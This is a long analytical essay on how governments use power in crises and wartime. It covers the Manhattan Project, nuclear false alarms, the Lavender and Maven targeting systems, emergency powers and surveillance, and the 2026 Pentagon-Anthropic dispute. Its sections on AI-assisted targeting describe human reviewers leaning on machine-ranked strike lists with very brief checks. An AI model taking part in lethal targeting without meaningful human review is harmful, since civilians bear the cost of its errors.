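The Manhattan Project tested an atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, less than three years after General Leslie Groves of the US Army took charge in September 1942. When he started, nobody had yet run a nuclear reactor. War has driven governments to some of their most impressive work. It has also led frightened officials to make huge decisions in secret, and left several countries with nuclear weapons that they could launch in response to a false alarm.

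### What governments can build in wartime

At its peak the Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people, and by the end of the war it had cost roughly $2 billion, under 1 per cent of American war spending. Nobody knew which way of making the bomb's fuel would work, so General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, paid for several at once and began building factories before the research was finished. Operation Warp Speed later took much the same approach to vaccines.

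Very few people outside the Manhattan Project could check it. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who led an inquiry into waste in war spending, asked about the project's mysterious factories. The secretary of war told him to leave them alone, and he did. He got a full briefing only in April 1945, almost two weeks after he became president.

A single success cannot show that wartime research is generally worthwhile, but *America, Jump-Started* (2023), by the economists Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat, offers broader evidence. The paper is about the Office of Scientific Research and Development, a civilian agency that ran the early work on the bomb and also funded radar, the mass production of penicillin and much else. The agency mostly contracted research out to universities and companies instead of building its own laboratories. Gross and Sampat used patent records to compare places and technical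 fields that had received a lot of this money with those that had received little. The heavily funded places and fields pulled ahead after the war and stayed ahead until at least the 1970s, with more new technology firms and more jobs in high-tech industry. The agency closed in 1947, so its spending cannot explain the later growth, which more likely came from researchers and firms attracting others.

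The agency favoured places that were already strong, such as the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and some of them might have flourished anyway. But they had not been pulling ahead in the same way before the war, which makes that less likely. The agency also had an easier job than most public research bodies, because in wartime the army and navy could say what they needed and use it at once.

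A state can be just as determined and waste the effort, as Germany did with the V-2 rocket. It put money and scarce engineers into a weapon that was far ahead of its time but had almost no effect on the war. More people died as prisoners building the rockets than died in the attacks.

### Decisions about the bomb

Many Manhattan Project scientists joined because they feared Hitler would get the bomb first. In November 1944 an American intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near having one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project's Los Alamos laboratory a few weeks later, but almost everyone else stayed, and the work continued at full speed after Germany surrendered in May 1945. American planners had discussed Japanese targets as early as 1943, so the end of the German threat mattered less to them than to the scientists.

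In June 1945 seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, led by the Nobel laureate James Franck, sent a report to the War Department. They argued that the United States could keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb for only a few years, and that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and destroy the trust needed for international control of the weapon. They proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of other nations in a desert or on a barren island. Within days, a panel of four senior physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer, advised that no demonstration was likely to end the war. A committee of officials had already recommended using the bomb without warning, and it stood by that advice.

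Leo Szilard, who had helped persuade President Roosevelt to look into an atomic bomb in 1939, organised a petition in July 1945. Seventy Chicago scientists signed the final version, which asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the Allies had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. The petition went through official channels, and Groves held it until 1 August. Truman was in Germany for the Potsdam conference and probably never saw it. American planes bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki three days later. Estimates of the death toll by the end of 1945 range from about 110,000 to 210,000.

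The signatories did not speak for all their colleagues. In a poll of 150 scientists at the Chicago laboratory that July, 15 per cent favoured whatever use would be most effective, and 46 per cent favoured a "military demonstration in Japan", which some may have understood to mean bombing a real target. Historians still argue about whether the bombings ended the war sooner, or whether the Soviet attack would have done so without them. Truman's choice is therefore not clear evidence of bad judgement.

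The way the government reached the decision is easier to criticise. Franck's group was right about the arms race. Groves had thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years to build a bomb, but it tested its first in August 1949. Yet nobody had to answer the group's arguments, and nobody had to decide whether a project begun against Germany should continue after the German threat had gone. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a national AI project to avoid this by requiring a decision on any safety concern.

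In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan for international control of nuclear weapons to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities and inspect the rest. No member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a country that cheated. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted countries to ban and destroy the bombs first and settle inspections later. Each government was asking the other to take the first risk. The Americans weakened their case by exploding another bomb, in a test at Bikini Atoll, about two weeks after Baruch's speech. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it was never adopted.

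A more generous plan might well have failed too. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945 and had spies at Los Alamos, so he had little reason to accept inspections that would have stopped him from catching up. The United States and China will face a similar problem over AI if one of them is ahead when talks begin, because the country that is behind will suspect that any limit is meant to keep it there.

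### A treaty broken in secret

The Soviet Union signed a ban on biological weapons and then broke it on an enormous scale. President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development and stockpiling of such weapons. The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three official custodians, yet in the same decade its leaders expanded their own programme and hid much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make medicines and vaccines. By the 1980s, the programme employed tens of thousands of people.

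In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB took away hospital records. American intelligence agencies suspected a leak, but some Western scientists found the official story plausible for years. One of them, the biologist Matthew Meselson, led a team to the city in 1992, the year President Yeltsin admitted that the military had been responsible. The team found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip of the city downwind of the laboratory.

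The convention provides for no inspectors, so outsiders had no right to check. Western governments began to understand the size of the programme only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain. According to later defectors, many people in the programme believed the Americans were cheating too. The Soviet state had plenty of capacity and was motivated by fear of a rival. Because the programme was secret, nobody who might have corrected the state, including Soviet citizens living near the laboratories, knew there was anything to correct.

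State biological weapons programmes are one of the hardest cases for those who would leave dangerous technology to governments, because so far only states have run programmes large enough to threaten whole countries. Aum Shinrikyo, a rich Japanese cult, tried to make biological weapons in the early 1990s, but as far as anyone knows it killed nobody with them. Bostrom fears that such groups will eventually succeed because the technology will become easier to use.

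### Three false alarms

Nuclear weapons pose a different problem, because even a government that never intends to start a war can start one by mistake. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for attacks, showed a massive Soviet missile strike. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at the headquarters of the American bomber force. Missile crews went on higher alert, and about ten fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command plane, without the president aboard. Within about six minutes, officers had checked with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected no missiles. The false alarm occurred because data simulating an attack had got into the live warning computers.

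In June 1980 a computer chip worth less than a dollar failed, and American screens showed changing numbers of incoming missiles. Bomber crews started their engines before officers found that the alarm was false.

In the best-known case, shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the control centre near Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He thought that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he did not trust the system, which was new. Ground radars detected no missiles. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the false alarm.

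Petrov had no launch button, though popular accounts sometimes have him refusing to press one. His job was to report, and people well above him would have had to decide whether to launch. But they would have had only minutes, and less than four weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board. Petrov later said that he had been only about half sure that the alarm was false.

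### Normal accidents or high reliability?

These episodes could show that the warning systems were dangerously fragile, or that the people running them caught every mistake. The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both readings in *The Limits of Safety* (1993).

High-reliability theory comes from studies of organisations such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. According to the theory, people can run dangerous technology almost without accidents if leaders put safety first, provide backups, train everyone constantly and learn from mistakes. The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic in his theory of "normal accidents". In some systems, the parts affect one another in ways nobody foresees, and trouble spreads faster than people can react. Perrow argued that such systems will have a serious accident sooner or later, and that backups can make accidents more likely by adding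 complexity.

Sagan went through the records of American nuclear forces and found many more close calls than he had expected, even though the forces had plenty of money, strict discipline and every reason to be careful. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the alarm for war instead, and pilots headed for the runway in fighters carrying nuclear weapons. An officer had to drive out and flash his lights to stop them.

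Backups sometimes created new dangers. In the 1960s the US Air Force kept a bomber flying near its warning radar at Thule in Greenland, so that if contact with the radar was lost, the crew could report whether the Soviets had destroyed it. In January 1968 one of these bombers, carrying four hydrogen bombs, caught fire and crashed about seven miles from the base. If it had hit the radar, commanders would have lost contact with the station and its backup at the same time, as they would have in an attack.

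The military also learned less than high-reliability theory predicts. On 28 October 1962 a radar station in New Jersey reported a missile flying from Cuba towards Tampa, Florida. Operators had been running a test tape when a satellite came over the horizon, and they confused the two. In 1979 NORAD also mistook simulated data for a real attack. It then moved its software testing to a separate site, but the faulty chip caused a different problem in 1980. Sagan also found that officers often had an interest in describing a near miss as proof that the safeguards worked.

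He concluded that the evidence fitted normal accidents theory better, though he did not claim that a nuclear accident was about to happen. Supporters of high reliability theory can fairly answer that none of these errors led to a launch, but the strength of that answer depends on how much a run of good outcomes can prove.

### What 80 years without nuclear war can prove

If the chance of nuclear war is the same every year, the chance of getting through 80 years without one is (1 − yearly risk) raised to the power 80.

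| Yearly risk of nuclear war | Chance of 80 years without one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02% |
| 1% | 45% |
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 0.01% | 99% |

The absence of nuclear war since 1945 practically rules out a yearly risk of 10 per cent. But it barely helps distinguish a yearly risk of 1 per cent from one of 0.1 per cent, because so many years without nuclear war are only about twice as likely under the lower risk. Someone who initially thought those two risks equally likely should now give the lower one a probability of about 67 per cent. That still implies a 23 per cent chance of nuclear war in the next 80 years, compared with 31 per cent before taking the years since 1945 into account. The evidence would favour the lower risk by 20 to one only after about 330 years without nuclear war.

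A constant rate is a simplification, since the risk was surely higher in October 1962 than at most other times. Counting the false alarms does not help much in estimating the risk either. If each of five serious alarms had a one-in-ten chance of starting a war, the chance of avoiding war in all five would still be 59 per cent. A record without catastrophe is even weaker evidence of safety for a new technology, because the record is short. A government or company that ran an AI system with a 10 per cent yearly risk of catastrophe would have an 81 per cent chance of getting through the first two years without one.

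### Reasons for some confidence

So few countries have the bomb because of choices governments made, not luck. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have it by the 1970s, but only nine have it today. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted international inspections. The five recognised nuclear powers promised to share peaceful nuclear technology and to work towards disarmament. South Africa later dismantled the six bombs it had built, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the weapons they inherited from the Soviet Union.

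The United States helped the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty work. Germany and Japan could do without a bomb because the United States promised to defend them, and American pressure stopped South Korea and Taiwan from building one. Inspections failed to prevent Iraq from running a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while it was a member. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later, and India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. Still, inspections gave governments some assurance that their neighbours were complying, which the Biological Weapons Convention never did.

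Leaders have repeatedly chosen not to use nuclear weapons, even when they were losing. The United States accepted defeat in Vietnam and the Soviet Union withdrew from Afghanistan without using them. This is evidence that governments can restrain themselves with the most destructive weapon they have. But it concerns deliberate decisions, and a leader who would never choose to start a nuclear war may still believe a false alarm and launch in response.

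### Lavender

In April 2024, +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call, published an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham into Lavender, a system that rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. According to the investigation, which drew on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war that followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Officers sometimes took about 20 seconds to check a target, whereas Petrov had a few minutes to assess a computer's warning.

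The officers said the army allowed them to rely on Lavender's lists after an internal check of a sample found the system right about 90 per cent of the time. Before a strike, they often checked little more than whether the target was a man. Many strikes hit family homes at night. To kill a junior militant, commanders reportedly accepted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians.

If these figures are right, the scale made both the error rate and the short checks far more serious. A 10 per cent error rate across 37,000 names would mean 3,700 people wrongly marked. One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could approve the whole list in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks.

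The Israeli army denied the central claim, saying that it did not use AI to identify militants or predict who was one, and that Lavender was merely a database for cross-checking intelligence. It said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently and officers to weigh the expected harm to civilians in every strike. The six officers, who were anonymous, gave their account of what people did in practice. Outsiders have not been able to inspect the system or the records of individual strikes. Only the strike records could show how far practice differed from the rules.

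### The school in Minab

Outsiders know more about one strike in the 2026 war between the United States and Iran. On 28 February, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The strike killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Some counts were higher, such as The Philadelphia Inquirer's (2026) figure of at least 175 deaths.

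The Pentagon had still not published its investigation in late October, but officials described the findings to Bloomberg. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* reports their account. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces, and American records still listed it as military, although the school had its own website. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, which found that a wall separating the school from the base had appeared between 2013 and 2016.

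One American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that had no link to the official target database, so commanders never saw the note. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, that database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on staff entering information by hand. Its automated replacement is years late.

After negotiations with Iran collapsed, planners had only days to assess more than 1,000 targets. If they had four days, a single team working around the clock would have had less than six minutes per target, and ten teams would have had about an hour. Intelligence staff, image specialists, lawyers and commanders all reviewed the school as a target, but they started from the same record and were confident it was right. Extra reviewers add little protection if they all rely on the same wrong information.

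US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody on the team reviewed the site. ProPublica reports that the cut was part of a wider retreat, in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made "lethality" a priority and the Pentagon's civilian protection programme was dissolved. Officials chose to give up expertise that could have reduced the risk of such a mistake.

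### What AI did in Minab

American forces used Maven, a system built by Palantir, throughout the campaign against Iran. It combined satellite images, radar signals and other intelligence into one picture of the battlefield, and suggested which unit should strike a target and how, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Military Times says that Maven ranked targets and drafted legal justifications for strikes using Claude, a model made by Anthropic, with which the Pentagon was then in dispute.

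None of the reporting shows that an AI system decided on its own to attack the school. The wrong record was years old, and people had failed to correct it. Former military officials quoted in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* therefore blamed humans. A similar mistake made without AI supports their view. In May 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, partly because the databases that should have protected it still listed the embassy's old address.

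But the Pentagon's investigators reportedly found that heavy dependence on AI had contributed. Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. A source told Bloomberg that after the strike, the company built tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target.

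Humans may have caused the original error, and AI may still have made it harder to catch. Niu warns of the same danger when officials rely on AI drafts. AI also let planners attempt far more strikes in a day than they could have checked by hand. If 1 per cent of the records were wrong, a list of 100 targets would contain one mistake and a list of 1,000 would contain ten.

It remains unclear whether Maven picked out the school itself. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) says that Bloomberg reported Maven had recommended the site, while The New Indian Express, also relying on Bloomberg, says the system's exact role is unresolved. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said only that he believed a human had made the final decision. No one has shown what Claude did with this target. According to The Decoder,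 it is also not known whether Central Command carried out an optional check of the intelligence, though a former senior official thought no commander would skip it on the first day of a campaign. Without these facts, we cannot tell whether a slower process without AI would have spared the school.

The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that a United Nations fact-finding mission called the strike an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. The mission found that American forces knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and recklessly went ahead. It did not settle the question about AI, but it said the forces had acted on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was there. This explanation differs from an outdated list of buildings, though both could be true. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued in March that using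 such old data was itself a failure to take all feasible precautions, as the laws of war require. On either view, commanders cannot excuse themselves by saying that the software did not warn them.

The government has been slow to account for the strike on the school. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost at once that the school had been hit. Egypt Independent reports that an independent investigation went to Central Command in April. In May, the command's head said the full inquiry was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In October, however, officials planned to hold the report until after the midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

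Congress may force the Pentagon to disclose more. The Senate's draft defence bill seeks to compel the release of the investigation report, and a provision Rep. Sara Jacobs added to the House version would require the Pentagon to give it to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion. The Pentagon could postpone that deadline by not finishing the investigation, which it still described as "ongoing" in October, although other officials said it had been all but complete for months.

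## Whether emergency powers and surveillance outlast the emergency

People who fear state power often argue that governments keep the powers they gain in a crisis. The best-known version of this argument is the economist Robert Higgs's *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), which held that the American government grew in the twentieth century largely by responding to emergencies such as the two world wars and the Great Depression. In his account, growth followed a *ratchet effect*, in which the government's powers grew in each crisis and afterwards shrank only part of the way back, so the next crisis started from a higher level.

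### How the ratchet works

In an emergency the public demands action, and officials prefer measures whose costs are hard to see. Conscripting soldiers, for example, costs the treasury much less than paying enough to attract volunteers, because the conscripts bear the difference. After the crisis, the staff and clients of new agencies want to keep them, and new laws can be used for other purposes. In 1917 Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act, which let the president control dealings in gold and foreign currency. In March 1933, in peacetime, President Roosevelt relied on it to close every bank in the country. Higgs also thought that people get used to a bigger government and stop objecting to it.

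The Mercatus Center's *The Research Program of Robert Higgs* points out that crises increased both the scale of government (roughly, how much it spends) and its scope (how many kinds of decision it makes). Scale can fall after a crisis without scope narrowing too. American federal spending rose from about 10 per cent of GDP in 1940 to over 40 per cent in 1944, then fell to about 11 per cent by 1948. But employers still deduct income tax from wages, as Congress required them to do in 1943.

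Higgs would be wrong if governments usually returned their emergency powers in full, or if they would have grown just as much without any crisis. Sweden stayed out of both world wars, yet its government came to take a larger share of the economy than the American one did. The economist Gary Anderson, who endorsed the thesis in the *Cato Journal*, thought that starting the story in 1900 limited longer comparisons. Earlier crises look different, since Congress let the Civil War income tax expire in 1872. Higgs answers that a crisis has lasting effects only where people already accept a larger role for government. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a supporter can explain any returned power by pointing to the ideas of the time.

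### What governments did in the pandemic

COVID-19 gave nearly every government a reason to take emergency powers at the same time. Kolvani, Lundstedt and colleagues (2021), at the V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research centre that measures democracy, tracked 144 countries from March 2020 to June 2021. They looked for seven types of violation: discrimination, breaches of rights that governments may never suspend under international law, abusive enforcement, measures without a time limit, excessive limits on the legislature, official disinformation and restrictions on the media. They did not count a lockdown as a violation in itself. They combined the seven types into a score from 0 to 1 and called 0.35 or more a major violation.

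| Violations of democratic standards | Countries in spring 2020 | Countries in spring 2021 | Countries by their worst quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 34 | 13 |
| Minor | 31 | 49 | 30 |
| Moderate | 59 | 42 | 57 |
| Major | 37 | 19 | 44 |

Of the 44 countries that were major violators at some point, 25 had left that group by the spring of 2021. Fourteen of the 44 were democracies. But 131 countries broke at least one standard during the period, and 110 were doing so at the end. The most common abuse was restricting the media, which 98 countries did severely for at least one quarter.

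These figures are encouraging, but they cannot show whether powers outlast an emergency, because the data stop before the pandemic ended. They also measure misconduct, so a government that kept a sweeping new law but stopped using it could score close to zero.

Courts made a clear difference in some countries. The prime minister of Lesotho shut down parliament in March 2020, but the High Court ruled this illegal in April and parliament resumed. Lesotho's score fell from 0.4 to 0.1. Malawi's courts blocked a national lockdown because the president had bypassed the legislature. In El Salvador, the courts ruled three times against President Nayib Bukele over arbitrary detentions, but he defied them. Kolvani and colleagues report that he orchestrated a purge of the judges in May 2021. In March 2022, the legislature declared a 30-day state of exception against criminal gangs, which it was still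 renewing more than three years later.

### Hungary's rule by decree

Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary declared a "state of danger" in March 2020, which let it override acts of parliament by decree. Telex's *After six years, special legal order ends in Hungary* (2026) reports that a minister gave assurances it would end sooner than in most European countries. The government lifted it that summer but brought it back in the autumn, and in May 2022 changed the justification from the pandemic to the war in Ukraine. It issued over 1,000 emergency decrees, more than a hundred of which had no visible connection with either the pandemic or the war. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights group, reports that a decree in February 2026 ended the lawsuits that Budapest and other local authorities had brought over a payment the state demanded from them.

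Orbán lost the April 2026 election, and the state of danger ended in mid-May. Horvath and Blackburn (2026) quote the new prime minister, Péter Magyar, as calling this a return to "normality". But Magyar had asked the outgoing government to prolong the emergency until the end of May to give him time to change the laws. Instead, Daily News Hungary reports, parliament passed a law on 9 May that made emergency decrees permanent. It preserved rules that include simpler administrative procedures and measures on energy supply, according to DLA Piper's *Hungary* (2026). Parliament can at least debate and amend a statute, but these rules remain in force after the emergency, as Higgs would have predicted.

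Magyar's government has also kept another of its predecessor's powers. In September it extended the "state of crisis caused by mass migration", in place since 2016, until the end of the year. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary Extends Abusive Migration State of Emergency* (2026) says the conditions that could justify it do not exist.

Other democracies gave up their pandemic powers much sooner. In March 2020 the Norwegian government asked parliament for six months of broad power to set laws aside. Lawyers objected, and parliament allowed one month and let a third of its members strike down any regulation made under the act. It extended the act once, and the powers expired in May. In Britain, most of the temporary powers in the Coronavirus Act expired after two years, in March 2022. But ministers had imposed the English lockdowns under a public health act of 1984, which is still in force. The expiry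 therefore removed less power than it seemed to, although the power used for the lockdowns was not a lasting gain from the pandemic, since it existed before.

### Tracking data put to other uses

Singapore's TraceTogether system recorded which people had been near each other, and ministers promised that officials would use the data only to trace infections. In January 2021, when nearly 80 per cent of residents had joined, a minister told parliament that the police could demand the data under the ordinary code of criminal procedure. They had already done so in a murder case. One minister who had made the promise said he had not been thinking of that code. Many people were angry, and within a month parliament limited police use of the data to investigations of seven kinds of serious crime and set a penalty of up to two years in prison for misuse. Singapore shut the system down in 2023 and deleted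 the data, except for the records in the murder case.

A legal ban may not stop police from using data collected for a health emergency. In late 2021, police in the German city of Mainz were investigating a death outside a restaurant and obtained the details of 21 guests from a check-in app called Luca, although the law forbade it. The prosecutors later apologised. Germany's official warning app was safer because it stored contacts on each user's phone, so there was no central record for the police to request.

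Officials in the Chinese city of Zhengzhou used health codes against protesters. In June 2022 people whose savings were frozen in several rural banks set out for the city to demand their money. The codes on their phones, which they needed to board a train or enter a shop, turned red as if they had been exposed to the virus. Investigators found that officials had done this to 1,317 depositors. After an outcry online and in the Chinese press, the city punished five officials and removed the most senior one from his post. An authoritarian government can therefore also correct an abuse, but only if it wants to. On 10 July men in plain clothes beat depositors who were protesting outside the central bank's Zhengzhou branch.

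### American telephone records

In October 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks, President Bush secretly authorised the National Security Agency (NSA) to collect Americans' telephone records in bulk. The records contained the numbers, times and lengths of calls but not what people said. From 2006 a secret court approved the collection under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, the main anti-terrorism law passed after the attacks. Analysts could start from a suspicious number and trace its contacts, their contacts, and those people's contacts. If everyone had 100 contacts and none overlapped, a single search would reach about a million people.

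The public learned of the programme in June 2013, when the contractor Edward Snowden gave documents to journalists. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal body with access to the classified files, reported in January 2014 that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years the records had helped identify one unknown suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to a Somali militant group, and the Board thought the FBI might have found him anyway. Three of the five members also concluded that the law did not authorise the programme.

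In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 215 did not authorize the NSA's bulk collection of phone records. The section was due to expire a few weeks later, and Congress replaced bulk collection with a system in which telephone companies kept the records and the NSA needed a court order to search them. Bulk collection stopped that November, after 14 years. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board later reported that the replacement had cost about $100 million and given the FBI new information only twice. The NSA shut down the replacement in early 2019, and its legal basis lapsed in March 2020.

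### Facial recognition and unrest in China

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues studied whether surveillance technology strengthens an authoritarian government, and whether such a government strengthens the companies that make the technology. They collected 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 and matched them with government purchasing contracts, including 28,023 between security agencies and facial-recognition companies.

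Police bought more of the technology after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (a district usually centred on a city) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much a figure typically varies, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. A booming city might have both more protests and more money for software, so the researchers ran a second analysis using only the unrest they could predict from local weather on days when there was unrest elsewhere in China. A thunderstorm may keep protesters at home, but it gives the police no obvious reason to buy software. This method gave a larger effect, between 0.35 and 0.38. However, it splits the data at random, and the middle estimate across 100 splits was 0.24.

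It is harder to tell whether the technology worked, because police buy most of it where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked at weather that usually favours unrest, and tested whether it had less effect where police already had more facial-recognition AI. An increase of one standard deviation in AI reduced the weather's effect by about a quarter, though given the standard error, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about half. Cameras alone made no difference, but AI and cameras together cut the effect by about half. AI bought by hospitals, schools and similar bodies had no clear effect, which counts against the explanation that well-run cities are calmer anyway.

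Police forces that bought AI also hired fewer people a year later, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. This is a small step towards the ruler Forethought describes, who can replace soldiers and officials with machines.

The companies benefited too. Within two years of a first security contract signed after unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49 per cent. About half of these were for commercial customers. Such contracts also tripled the chance that a company would start exporting, though from a very low level. Companies without contracts did not seem to lose out.

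The study states that it does not show that AI keeps the Communist Party in power. It infers the political purpose of a contract from its timing. Although the weather varied by chance, the amount of AI each city owned did not, so other differences between cities could explain part of the result. News reports may miss some unrest, and the data end before today's AI models. The finding most relevant to Higgs is that equipment purchases jumped after unrest and then fell back, but the police kept what they had bought and could use it against the next protest.

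### The present trend

Governments now hold these tools while checks on their power are weakening in many countries. *Democracy Report 2026*, V-Dem's latest annual survey (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. It reports that 44 countries were becoming more autocratic, up from 12 in 2005, and only 18 were becoming more democratic. The level of democracy for the average person has fallen back to where it was in 1978. The average country has fallen much less, to its 1995 level. The drop is larger for the average person because several of the most populous countries have become less democratic.

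For the first time in over 50 years, V-Dem does not classify the United States as a liberal democracy. The country's score for legislative checks on the president fell by a third in 2025, to the lowest level in more than a century. Its election scores remained stable.

V-Dem relies heavily on the judgement of thousands of experts, who may have become more pessimistic. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng looked at more objective signs, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, and found little evidence of a worldwide decline over the previous decade. Their data ended before 2025 and so do not cover the recent American change. The trend also covers democracy as a whole, so it does not show that emergency powers caused the decline.

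### What made governments give powers back

Expiry dates helped most when legislators and the public knew what a power had achieved. The original Patriot Act set 16 of its provisions to expire at the end of 2005, and Congress made 14 of them permanent. It also renewed Section 215 several times while the telephone programme was secret. Congress ended the programme at the first deadline after Snowden's leak and the Board's report. An expiry date in an AI law would therefore do more good if an independent body had to report what a power had achieved before it came up for renewal. Such bodies are easy to disable, though. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the Board's three Democratic members, which left it without a quorum.

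Courts have a mixed record. The secret court that approved the telephone programme normally heard only the government's side, while the appeals court that ruled against it heard both. Courts can also prolong emergency measures. From March 2020 the United States used a public health order, Title 42, to expel migrants about 2.8 million times. Health officials tried to end the order in spring 2022, but a federal judge ruled that they had not followed the proper procedure, and it lasted until May 2023.

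An election ended rule by decree in Hungary, but voters sometimes want an emergency to continue. In El Salvador, murders fell sharply under the state of exception, and President Nayib Bukele won re-election in 2024 by a huge margin. Publicity mattered in nearly every case where a government backed down, even in Zhengzhou, where the press was not free.

Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75 per cent more likely to decline during a declared state of emergency (cited in Bederke, 2020, *International Day of Democracy*). The declarations may not explain all of this increase, because leaders who want more power may be quicker to declare an emergency, and the crisis itself may also weaken democracy.

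The evidence that courts, expiry dates, a free press and elections help end emergency powers is weaker still. It comes from a few well-known cases, and powers that lapsed quietly attract little attention. The four conditions also tend to occur in the same countries, so it is hard to say which matters most. Leaders who mean to keep their powers may attack the courts first, as Bukele did, so independent courts are partly a sign of a government that would have given the powers back anyway.

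One comparison within the United States holds most of these conditions constant. Section 702, a surveillance law from 2008, lets the NSA collect the communications of foreigners abroad, including their messages to Americans. It also has an expiry date, and Snowden exposed its use at the same time. But the Oversight Board judged this programme valuable, and Congress renewed the law in 2018 and again in 2024. The two programmes differ in other ways, since one targeted foreigners and the other covered everyone, but the contrast suggests that governments most readily give up powers that do not work. A government with very capable AI would probably find the technology useful.

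## How the United States government handled frontier AI in 2026

Until 2026 nobody knew how the US government would decide who may use a particular AI model. The Trump administration had promised to leave the industry alone and, according to Semafor, began by removing the previous administration's rules on safety reviews. Between February and October 2026, the administration blacklisted a leading developer, caused a worldwide shutdown of two models, began reviewing new models under unpublished rules and got six companies to sign a safety accord. Eight months is a short record, but it is more direct evidence of officials' competence and motives in governing AI than their handling of a pandemic or a war.

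### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The company's terms for the military always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a human decision. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, worked with those terms for a long time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out this history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

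In the autumn of 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Claude was not reliable enough to kill people on its own, and that Congress had not written the surveillance laws with AI in mind.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei on 24 February that these concerns were understandable, but that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. This argument is serious because voters can remove a president who misuses the army, but not a company's chief executive. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), the America First Policy Institute, a pro-administration think tank, objects to a vendor keeping control over lawful military uses of a product that missions depend on.

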